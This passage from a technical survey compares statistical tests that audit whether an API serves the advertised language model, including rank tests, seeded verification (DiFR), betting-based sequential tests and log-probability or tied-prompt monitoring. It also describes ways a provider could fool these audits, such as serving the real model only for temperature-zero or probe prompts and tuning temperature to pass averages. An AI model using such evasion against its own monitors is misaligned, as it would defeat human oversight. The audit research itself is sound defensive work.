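| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.86–0.89 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank test detected the jailbreak instructions, which tell a model to ignore its safety rules, much more easily than compressed weights, and it was useless for detecting the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples, harmless or harmful, within the first pass through them.

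Both tests had 100 replies from the suspect, but the rank test also used 10,000 reference replies, which required only local computing time. Ranking scores within each prompt also matters. When Zhu and colleagues pooled the same scores from all prompts and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the result for 4-bit Gemma fell from 0.39 to 0.02.

The rank test is less sensitive than position matching to trivial formatting. Position matching flagged Hugging Face's Mistral service in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each reply. The rank test flagged it in 19% of trials, and position matching flagged it in 21% after Zhu and colleagues restored the space. The rank test also sends each ordinary prompt only once, which makes the audit harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues have not tried the test on a provider that knows the method and reroutes revealing prompts.

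### What the ranks can miss

Reducing a reply to one number loses information. Suppose the reference model answers with a colour and an animal, choosing "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40%, then "fox" 60% of the time and "owl" 40%. "Red owl" and "blue fox" each have a probability of 24% and the same log-rank, because each combines a most likely word with a second most likely word. A suspect model that never answers "red owl" and answers "blue fox" 48% of the time produces perfectly uniform ranks, although its total variation distance from the reference is 0.24.

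The two tests miss different changes. Position matching would detect this change, because "blue" becomes more common, but it missed the earlier one in which cats and dogs swapped places. The log-rank would help there, because the reference model never generates "dog" after "the".

Zhu and colleagues also analyse how many prompts the rank test needs. They assume that the k-th most likely token has a probability proportional to 1/kˢ, with the same s at every position. If an alteration keeps the order of the tokens but changes s slightly, the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the change in s. The number also rises steeply when s is large, because the most likely token then has nearly all the probability. This fits the results on coding prompts, where the score for 4-bit Gemma was only 0.14. But the formulas are only a guide, because real models concentrate the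 probability on one token at some positions and spread it over many at others. The proof also treats the score as the rank of a single token.

As with the MMD, a mixing weight of w reduces the signal to w² times its full size. *API-TAIL* tested an adapted version of the rank test on two advertised models, with 200 requests and a substitute writing 10% of the replies. The test had zero power for both models, partly because the threshold had to be high enough to pass 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running each model.

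*API-TAIL*'s own test, calibrated on the same configurations, detected these substitutions in 33% and 89% of audits. It counts replies that are far too surprising under the reference model. This makes it closer to the likelihood ratio, which a few replies can dominate. However, the comparison that favours this test comes from *API-TAIL* itself, and nobody seems to have repeated it independently.

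### Attributing a collection of texts

Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, ask whether a given model wrote most of a collection of texts. Their tool, Anubis, needs only the texts from the suspect, plus samples and probabilities from the reference model.

Anubis draws as many reference texts as there are suspect texts and sorts both sets into buckets by their probability under P. One bucket holds texts with probabilities between ½ and 1, the next holds those between ¼ and ½, and so on. It then runs two tests:

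- The global test adds up the shares of texts in successive buckets for each set, and rejects if the largest gap between the two running totals exceeds a threshold.
- The local test looks inside each bucket. For a text that occurs a times in the suspect set and b times in the reference set, it calculates ((a − b)² − a − b)/(a + b), and it rejects if the sum over all texts in the bucket is too large.

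If the models are identical, the local sum is zero on average. With 100 replies from each model in the colour example, "red owl" would occur about 0 times in the suspect set and 24 in the reference set, which adds 23 to the sum. "Blue fox" would occur about 48 and 24 times, which adds 7. The local test therefore detects the change that the rank test misses. But a text that occurs only once in the two sets together adds (1 − 1)/1 = 0, so if replies are long and never repeat, only the global test can find a difference. The global test can't distinguish between texts of similar probability.

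The evidence for Anubis comes from experiments, because its theoretical guarantee does not apply to real language models. The guarantee is that, given enough samples, the procedure has at least a 4/5 probability of accepting a suspect whose distance from P is within a small tolerance, and of rejecting one whose distance is beyond a larger limit. Even with zero tolerance, the number of samples needed grows with the square root of the number of possible replies. For 250-token replies from Llama 3, that square root has more than 600 digits. The theorem also requires P to be spread almost evenly over all possible replies, and no language model comes close to that.

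Canonne and colleagues mixed programs from a target model, either DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B or CodeGemma 2B, with programs from Stable Code 3B. They used 164 short programming problems and 2,000 programs per problem. They measured performance by the AUROC, which here is the probability that the tool ranks a collection mostly from the target above one mostly from the other model. The AUROC exceeded 0.9 when the target had written at least 90% of one collection and at most 30% of the other. This performance is useful for attribution, but it is little evidence of whether the tool can detect a component that writes 1% of the replies.

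The probability of a text is also harder to calculate when the tester doesn't have its tokens, because several token sequences can produce the same text. For example, GPT-2 can write "a!=b" with two different sequences. Anubis estimates the probability by adding up the probabilities of the alternative sequences for short stretches of text.

### Checking one computation

All the tests so far accept any replies that P could plausibly have produced. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and requires the server to return the particular reply that the model gives with an agreed seed. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always yields the same sequence.

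Many serving programs, including vLLM, add a random number to each token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes probabilities, and choose the token with the highest total. Suppose "tea" has a logit of 2.0 and "coffee" 1.5, so that "tea" is chosen 62% of the time. If the seed gives random numbers of 0.3 for "tea" and 1.1 for "coffee", the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, and an honest server has to return "coffee".

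A quantized copy might have logits of 2.3 and 1.35 instead. With the same random numbers, its totals are 2.6 and 2.45, so it returns "tea". A distribution test would not flag this token, because it is the likelier one. DiFR gives it a penalty of 2.6 − 2.3 = 0.3, the difference between the verifier's highest total and its total for "tea". A token that matches the verifier's choice has a penalty of zero. The verifier caps very large penalties and averages over many tokens.

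The verifier runs the server's reply through the reference model and checks each token given the tokens before it, rather than generating a new reply. Tiny rounding differences occasionally change a token, and everything after it may then differ. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that separate runs mostly agree on the next token until the first mismatch. Comparing whole replies therefore fails, while DiFR counts one mismatch and continues with the next token.

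On Llama 3.1 8B, honest servers with various hardware and software matched the verifier on about 99% of tokens. A 4-bit version of the model matched on 92%. Even a server with the wrong seed matched on 76%, because many tokens have a probability near 1 and are almost always sampled whatever the seed. Most tokens therefore provide little evidence, so the verifier needs to check many of them.

Karvonen and colleagues had the most trouble with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The figures below give the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered server has a worse score than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

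| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and keeping it in 8 bits saves memory. The temperature change was hard to detect because the honest servers used different hardware. When the verifier and server had the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

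Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that resembles a rarely active component: on 1% of tokens, it ignored the logits and picked at random between the two most likely tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average penalty did not reveal the bug, but counting only the most extreme penalties separated buggy from normal output almost perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

The seed also makes cheating harder. Without it, a verifier can use the average log-probability of the returned tokens, but this needs about five to ten times as many samples to detect some alterations, such as quantization. A provider can also defeat this check by lowering the temperature of a quantized model until the average matches the expected value. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the check's accuracy to near chance, while DiFR still worked. Karvonen and colleagues argue that distribution tests are generally open to such manipulation,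 but they did not try the attack on the rank test, which compares the whole distribution of ranks, not just an average.

DiFR detects 8-bit quantization within a few thousand tokens, while the rank test often fails to detect it. The rank test uses 100 replies of up to 30 tokens each, or at most 3,000 tokens, so both methods need a similar amount of text from the suspect model. The models and settings were different, but the comparison suggests that most of the gain comes from knowing the random numbers used in sampling.

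DiFR can also check each reply separately, so honest replies would not dilute the evidence of a hidden behaviour. If an added component wrote a whole reply without following the seed, that reply would look much like the output of a server with the wrong seed, and 100 tokens might be enough to identify it. The verifier would still have to check an affected reply, and with w = 0.01 it would need about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of including one. Checking that many replies separately also raises the chance of a false alarm.

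DiFR requires the model's weights, the server's sampling code and a service that accepts seeds. It can't find a backdoor that is already in the weights, because the verifier's copy would reproduce it. DiFR doesn't need a seed at temperature zero, where decoding is greedy. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to check five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's replies were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit weights it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could evade this check by running the real model only for requests at temperature zero.

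A test needs far fewer tokens if the provider cooperates more. In the variant Activation-DiFR, the server sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations, and two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But the record shows only that the server ran the text through the right model, so the provider could write any text it liked and still send a valid record. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also depends on the provider's cooperation, and uses verifiable computation to audit randomly selected requests.

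### Requirements and reach of each method

| Method | Needed from the suspect | Needed from the reference | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | Replies, and their probabilities under Q or a candidate for Q | Probabilities of the same replies | The specified alternative, with the highest possible power |
| Rank-based uniformity test | One reply per prompt | About 100 replies per prompt, and token ranks | Hidden instructions, fine-tuning and many cases of 4-bit weights; rarely 8-bit weights or a 10% substitute |
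| Anubis | About 2,000 texts per prompt | As many texts, and the probabilities of both sets | Whether the model wrote most of the texts or few of them |
| DiFR | Replies, seed and sampling code; no seed at temperature zero | Weights, and one pass over each reply | 4-bit weights in hundreds of tokens; an 8-bit cache in thousands |

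## How can a served model be tested repeatedly without accumulating false alarms?

A provider can change a model at any time, so a model that passes a test in March may fail it in April. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt on the social network X. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025 before anyone noticed. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A customer or auditor has to keep testing to catch such changes, but repeating an ordinary test soon produces a false alarm.

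### Repeating an ordinary test

If the tester runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on fresh replies every day, the probability that an unaltered model passes n tests in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which is 49% after 14 days and 1% after 90. The tester should expect about 18 false alarms in a year of daily tests and about 438 in a year of hourly tests.

If a tester adds each day's replies to the earlier ones and retests the whole collection, false alarms still accumulate, though more slowly than with separate daily tests because successive results resemble each other. For an average that follows a normal distribution, ten equally spaced tests raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%, and a tester who never stops will eventually reject every unaltered model.

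The Bonferroni correction would control the false alarms but greatly reduce the power of each test. For 365 daily tests of the yes/no prompt, with 100 replies each, it raises the threshold from 59 yeses to 69. This lowers the power of one day's test against the 60% model from 62% to about 4%. The tester also has to decide in advance how many tests to run.

### Testing by betting

Testing by betting lets the tester check the evidence after every reply and stop at any time. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis before each observation. The observation then multiplies the wealth by a factor called an e-value, which is never negative. If the null hypothesis is true, the e-value must average at most 1, whatever the earlier observations were.

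For the yes/no prompt, a tester who suspects that the model answers "yes" 60% of the time can use the likelihood ratio as the factor. A "yes" multiplies the wealth by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and a "no" by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the model is unaltered, the two answers are equally likely, so the average factor is 1.

The tester rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Ville's inequality (1939) guarantees that if the model is unaltered, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. To see why, call this probability p and suppose the tester stops on reaching 20. The average final wealth is then at least 20p. Fair bets cannot raise the average above its starting value of 1, so p is at most 1/20.

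If each reply multiplied the wealth by 1.05, the test would stop after 62 replies, because 1.05⁶¹ is 19.6 and 1.05⁶² is 20.6. In practice, the wealth goes up and down. Under the 60% model, its logarithm rises by an average of 0.6 × log(1.2) + 0.4 × log(0.8) = 0.020 per reply. A total rise of log(20) = 3.0 therefore takes about 150 replies on average, though individual runs vary widely.

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that betting on likelihood ratios is equivalent to Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s without the lower limit at which Wald's test accepts the null hypothesis. *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes* (2026) applies the same stopping rule to a single text, so a detector can read it token by token and stop once the evidence for a watermark is strong enough.

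P-values from repeated tests can't be combined by multiplying them. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) points out that the product of independent e-values is again an e-value, but the product of p-values is generally not a p-value. For example, two p-values of 0.2 multiply to 0.04, but two independent tests of an unaltered model give a product that low about 17% of the time.

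A tester can still turn an ordinary test into a bet by multiplying the wealth each day by 1/(2√p), where p is that day's p-value. This is valid because the factor averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 0.71 and a p-value of 0.05 by 2.24, so four consecutive days at 0.05 would bring the wealth to 25 and end the test. The tester needs fresh replies from both models every day, because comparing each day's replies with one stored reference sample would carry the same chance error into every bet.

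Betting also takes longer to detect a change that comes late. While the model is unaltered, the wealth in the yes/no example tends to shrink, and after 1,000 replies it is typically around 10⁻⁹. If the provider then switches to the 60% model, the tester needs about 1,160 more replies for the wealth to reach 20.

One remedy is to divide the initial wealth into 365 equal parts and start betting with a new part each day. The total remains a fair bet, so Ville's inequality still applies. A part that starts on the day of the switch has to grow by a factor of 7,300, which takes about 440 replies. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) also uses restarts to detect changes when monitoring credit-risk models.

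### Auditing one behaviour

The tester in the yes/no example knew what to bet on, but in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues train a small neural network to learn the bet from the data. The tester only has to choose a behaviour score, a function that gives every reply a number between 0 and 1. For toxicity, they use Perspective API, whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic.

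The baseline model and the current model answer the same prompt, and their replies receive the scores b and b′. The wealth is then multiplied by

factor = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here φ is the betting function, which the network computes, and ε is the tolerance, which is zero if the tester wants to detect any change. φ stays between −½ and ½, so the factor is always positive. If both models' scores have the same distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average and the factor averages 1.

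Suppose the network has learned to score harmless replies 0.2 and toxic replies −0.2. The factor is 1.4 if only the current model's reply is toxic, 0.6 if only the baseline's is, and 1 otherwise. If 5% of the baseline's replies and 15% of the current model's are toxic, independently of each other, the wealth reaches 20 after about 114 prompts on average.

After each batch of prompts, the network trains on all the scores so far to make the wealth grow as fast as possible. The updated network bets only on the next batch, because betting on scores it had already seen could grow the wealth even if nothing had changed.

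A positive tolerance ε allows for harmless changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the two score distributions as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted betting function φ can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds exp(ε), so the wealth can't grow on average.

The team tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning each model on unsafe replies removed its safety training and produced ten altered checkpoints. The team compared every checkpoint with its original on up to 2,000 prompts and repeated each comparison 48 times. With the tolerance set to zero, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect checkpoints further from the original.

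When Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself, the betting test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test applied after every 25 prompts reached a false-alarm rate of 8.3% for two of the three models. That is only two of the 24 runs per model, so Ville's inequality is a stronger argument for betting than this experiment. One of the ten Llama checkpoints also had an 8% false-alarm rate when compared with itself, but a test with a true rate of 5% would produce two or more false alarms in 24 runs about a third of the time.

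The test can also detect side effects of training. Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and average toxicity rose in all five resulting models. The model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences became more toxic than a version trained to refuse fewer requests. The test flagged all five models in every run when its tolerance was just large enough to permit different sampling settings.

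The result depends heavily on the tolerance. In a translation experiment, the team set the tolerance to the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. With Llama 3 8B as the baseline, the test then detected a switch to Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, in nearly every run after 100 prompts. With Llama 3 70B as the baseline, worked examples made a much larger difference, so the tolerance was wider. A switch to Aya 23 35B raised the average translation score from 0.079 to 0.123, but the test raised no alarm in ten runs of up to 600 prompts.

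The audit can't detect a change that the behaviour score doesn't measure. If a model starts to recommend one company's products in the same polite tone, the distribution of toxicity scores stays the same, and more prompts won't reveal the change. The network can bet on several scores at once, but the tester has to think of them. Richter and colleagues state that the test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which may not appear on general prompts.

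### Tracking the first token

A tester who wants to detect any change in the model, not just in one behaviour, can look for small shifts in token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* does this very cheaply. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually 5 to 20.

This works because fine-tuning and quantization typically change all of a model's weights, so even an unrelated prompt gives slightly different probabilities. The choice of prompt made little difference. A 33-token prompt improved performance by only about one percentage point over the shortest one.

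The log-probabilities also vary between identical requests to an unaltered model, because the server processes each request together with others and may use different hardware. The tester therefore repeats the request, averages each token's log-probability over the repeats, and calculates

S = the average, over all tokens observed, of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

If three tokens have mean log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 before and −0.62, −1.05 and −3.03 after, then S = (0.12 + 0.15 + 0.03)/3 = 0.10. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester gives it the lowest log-probability on that list. The tester then uses a permutation test to calculate the p-value.

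The team built a benchmark called TinyChange to find the smallest change that each method can detect. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five models. Some were fine-tuned, for as little as one step on a single conversation, and others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added. The table gives each method's AUROC, which here is the probability that the test statistic is higher for an altered model than for the original. It also gives the cost of running the test hourly for a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

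| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Position matching (Model Equality Testing) | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the top two methods, log-probability tracking and the algebra questions, overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower price. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of one weight in 1,024, while position matching needed about half the weights to be missing.

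All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, one LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning did.

The results suggest that a tester could detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger, because the fine-tuning that installs it may also shift the first token after "x". TinyChange contains no backdoored models, so this is untested. It would also work only if the tester had recorded the model's outputs before someone installed the backdoor.

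### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Most services do not return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of working endpoints (each one model served by one provider) returned them. Chauvin and colleagues developed B3IT, a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token.

Suppose two tokens have far higher logits than all the others, and their logits differ by g. At temperature T, the model chooses the higher one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)). If a tiny alteration to the model changes g from 0 to 0.01, this probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at temperature 1, and the tester would need about 430,000 replies to detect the change with 95% power. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a few replies are enough.

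When the top tokens are not tied, a low temperature hides small changes instead of amplifying them. If one token leads by 0.5, it is sampled practically every time at temperature 0.001, so increasing its lead to 0.51 makes no visible difference.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For two tokens, the strength of the evidence in each reply is

p(1 − p) × (δ/T)²

where p is the probability of the leading token and δ is a small change in g. The number of replies needed is inversely proportional to this quantity. With a tie, p(1 − p) is ¼ at every temperature, so the evidence grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without one, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, and the evidence vanishes.

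A prompt can give different answers even at temperature zero if its top two tokens have nearly equal logits. Computers round logits, so exact ties can occur that would almost never occur with real numbers, and small numerical differences between requests can change which token ranks first.

The tester can easily recognise tied prompts, which have two or more equally likely answers, from text alone. The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, both will appear within three tries 75% of the time. The tester then sends each selected prompt 50 times to record its normal mix of answers.

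For each later check, Chauvin and colleagues send five tied prompts three times each. They calculate the total variation distance between the new and recorded answers for each prompt, then average the five distances. If an alteration to the model has broken a tie between two equally likely tokens, all three answers are the same and the distance is 0.5. An unaltered model also gives three identical answers to a quarter of such prompts, but does so on all five only 0.1% of the time.

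B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. Position matching at temperature zero reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67. B3IT also detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. Log-probability tracking did slightly better where it was available.

Chauvin and colleagues then looked for tied prompts on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They tried up to 2,000 prompts on each endpoint and found at least one tied prompt on 78% of them. They excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so this result may not hold for the most expensive models. The method could not work on two endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning, including the first token.

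### What monitoring has found

The log-probability team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected 1.7 million responses. They compared each set of 24 hourly samples with the 24 before it. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means a typical token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. This strict rule probably misses changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, so the sensitivity measured on TinyChange does not apply to the field results.

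The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was highest at Fireworks (2.2), while 19 OpenAI endpoints had no suspected changes. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37. At least one was probably superficial. The tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests that the service changed how it converts tokens to text.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. The team wrote to some providers in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. We therefore don't know how many of the 37 changes were real, or how many others the rule missed.

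B3IT has some outside confirmation. In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They reported a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. One was Together AI's endpoint for Mistral 7B, and the provider's public changelog shows that on January 29 it redirected requests for that model to a different one, Ministral 3 14B. Two others were DeepSeek V3 endpoints at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected DeepSeek V3 to a newer version around that time, but this is only indirect evidence about the other two providers.

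Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies used different endpoints, dates and alarm rules, so the higher rate does not show that providers now change their models more often.

New hardware or software could also trigger an alarm from either method, and ties seem especially sensitive to such changes. If a prompt produced a tie at one provider, the odds of a tie at another provider of the same model were only 2.4 times as high as for other prompts. Either the providers serve slightly different versions of the model, or the ties depend partly on the machines.

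Unlike betting, neither alarm rule has a proven limit on false alarms over time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents an intermediate approach called Stability Monitor. It regularly sends a fixed set of prompts, compares the replies with earlier ones using a permutation test, and combines the p-values over time to decide when a stable period has ended. In controlled trials, it detected changes of model, version, quantization and serving software. In the field, the same model was more stable at some providers than at others.

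These monitors work best when every request goes to the altered model. Suppose a fault affects a random 16% of requests, the peak share in the Anthropic case. Each average log-probability then moves only 16% as far as it would if every request were affected. To raise S above 1.0, the fault would have to change a typical token's probability by a factor of about 500. Only two or three of B3IT's 15 requests per check would reach a faulty server.

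A provider could also recognise the prompt "x" as a test and answer it with the old model, or refuse requests for very short outputs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. The log-probability team noticed because their one-token requests started to fail.

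## How many samples does a general test need?

Each test described so far looks for particular kinds of change, such as shifts in token frequencies or toxicity scores. A general test looks for any change above a certain size. It should accept an unaltered model and reject any suspect model whose total variation distance from the reference is at least d, each with a probability of, say, 3/4. Computer scientists have studied this problem, called distribution testing, since about 2000. Their proofs give the number of samples needed only up to a constant factor.

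### Repeated replies and the square root

If the tester knows the reference distribution over n possible replies, a general test needs about √n/d² samples from the suspect. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the settled rate for this problem, which is called identity testing. Some tests achieve this rate, and no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

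To see where the square root comes from, suppose that every reply has 20 tokens, each 0 or 1, and that the reference model gives all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 replies equally often. The suspect model picks the first 19 tokens the same way but looks up the last one in a hidden, fixed table that assigns a random 0 or 1 to each possible beginning. The suspect therefore gives half of the replies twice as often as the reference does and never gives the other half, so the distance is 0.5.

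The tester learns nothing until two replies share their first 19 tokens. Until then, each last token comes from a new entry in a random table, so it has the same distribution as the reference model's coin toss. 100 replies form 4,950 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 524,288 chance of sharing its first 19 tokens, so the chance that any pair does is below 1%. Averaged over all possible tables, the power of any test on 100 replies therefore exceeds its false-alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

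The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of samples, so repeats start to appear at around √n samples. This is the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.

*Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest test of this kind, which counts pairs of identical replies. A sample of 5,000 replies contains about 12.5 million pairs. About 12 of these are identical for the reference model and about 24 for the suspect. These counts typically vary by 3 to 5 by chance, so a threshold of 18 classifies the model correctly most of the time.

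The same count explains the d² in the formula. Two replies from a uniform distribution match with probability 1/n, the lowest possible. If the suspect's distribution is at distance d from uniform, the probability is at least (1 + 4d²)/n. N samples give about N²/2 pairs, so the suspect produces at least 2N²d²/n extra matches on average. The number of matches also varies by chance, by about N/√(2n), and the extra matches exceed this variation once N is of the order of √n/d².

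Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that 800√n/d² samples are enough for a 3/4 chance of the right verdict, expressed in terms of the total variation distance d. That would be 3.3 million replies in the example, where 5,000 do reasonably well, so the constants in such proofs are a poor guide to how many samples a test needs in practice.

Real reference distributions are not uniform, but a tester who knows P can make them uniform. If P gives "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, the tester replaces each "yes" with a random whole number from 1 to 7 and each "no" with one from 8 to 10. If Q equals P, all ten numbers are equally likely. Otherwise, their distribution is as far from uniform as Q is from P. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a reduction of this kind increases the number of samples needed by only a constant factor.

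### When the reference is unknown or inexact

A tester who compares two commercial services has only samples from each. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, prove that this takes about

√n/d² or n^(2/3)/d^(4/3) samples, whichever is larger.

With a million possible replies and d = 0.1, the test needs on the order of 215,000 samples, compared with 100,000 when the reference is known. It needs more because the tester doesn't know which replies are common. Common replies repeat often in both samples, and these repeats obscure the few that come from rare replies, where the difference may lie. With a known reference, the tester can calculate how many repeats to expect from each reply and account for them.

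If the reference model runs on the tester's own computer, its samples are easy to get. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives an optimal test for samples of unequal size, so the tester can draw more replies from the reference model and fewer from the suspect.

With the right test, greater confidence takes fairly few extra samples. Cutting the chance of a wrong verdict from 10% to 0.1% by majority vote would require running the test nine times, with fresh samples each time. The test in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) needs far fewer samples for the same improvement, since the n^(2/3) term in its sample size grows by a factor of only 1.44 and the √n term by 1.73.

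Tolerance for small differences costs much more. An identity test promises to accept only a suspect that matches P exactly, and honest services seldom do. A tolerant test accepts any distance up to some value a and rejects any distance of d or more. Canonne, Jain and colleagues show that, up to a logarithmic factor, this takes about

√n/d² + (n/log n) × (a/d² or (a/d²)², whichever is larger)

With a million possible replies and d = 0.1, accepting distances up to 0.05 raises the order of the number of samples needed from 100,000 to almost two million, which is more than the number of possible replies. In this case, the test can accept distances only up to about 0.001 without raising that order.

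Counting repeats is not enough for a tolerant test. Suppose a second suspect matches the uniform reference in the earlier example, except that it gives one reply an extra probability of 0.001. It produces about as many identical pairs as the model with the hidden table, although its distance from the reference is only 0.001, compared with 0.5 for that model. An identity test may reject both, but a tolerant test may have to accept the second suspect and reject the model with the hidden table, so the tester needs to find out how the differences are spread over the replies. Here the tester would notice that the extra repeats all involve the same reply, but in the worst case the tester has to learn nearly the whole distribution.

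### Whole replies

In text, the number of possible replies, n, multiplies with every token. With two possible tokens at each of L positions, n is 2^L and √n is 2^(L/2). For 50 tokens, √n is 2²⁵, or about 34 million, so with d = 0.1 a test needs on the order of √n/d², or 3.4 billion, samples. Every two additional tokens double that number. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (2025) therefore describes ordinary sampling as ineffective for long strings.

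The rate of √n/d² already assumes that the tester knows P completely, so access to the reference model's probabilities does not remove this limit. The limit therefore also applies to the rank test and Anubis, which use only text from the suspect.

A language model is far from uniform, and this does help. The cost in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* depends on P itself. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is

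(the sum over all replies y of P(y)^(2/3))^(3/2) / d²

For n equally likely replies, this is again √n/d². If one token has a probability of 90% and the other 10% at each of 50 positions, the numerator falls from 34 million to about 30,000. Canonne, Jain and colleagues give a sharper version that leaves out the rarest replies, up to a total probability of about d. The numerator still grows exponentially with the length of the reply. Without this refinement, the numerator in the 90% example rises by 23% with every token and exceeds 10²² at 250 tokens.

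### How prefix queries avoid the exponential cost

Prefix queries, which return only the next token after a chosen beginning, quickly expose the hidden table. The tester writes any 19 tokens and requests the next one ten times. The suspect model gives the same token every time, while the reference model has a 1 in 512 chance of doing so.

If the replies had 50 tokens and the table fixed the last one, a tester with whole replies would need about 34 million of them to expect one pair with the same first 49 tokens. Ten prefix queries at the last position would still be enough. A tester who did not know the position could try ten queries at each of the 50 positions, or 500 in total, with a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

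Other differences also affect the next-token distributions, because a model generates every reply one token at a time. If the distance between the distributions of whole replies is d, the next-token distances along a reference reply sum to at least d on average. With L = 50 and d = 0.1, the average next-token distance is at least 0.002. That is small, but a tester can measure it by repeatedly sampling the next token after the same text.

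Price and colleagues work out how many queries it takes to estimate the total variation distance itself to within d with 90% probability. The number depends on what each query returns.

**Exact probabilities.** If both models return exact next-token probabilities, the tester can multiply them to get P(y) and Q(y) for any reply. The method then uses the identity

d(P, Q) = the average, over replies y drawn from P, of max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y))

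This holds because weighting 1 − Q(y)/P(y) by P(y) gives P(y) − Q(y), so the average adds up the amounts by which P exceeds Q. In the hidden-table example, half of the reference replies have Q(y) = 0 and contribute 1, while the other half are twice as likely under Q as under P and contribute 0, so the average is 0.5, as expected.

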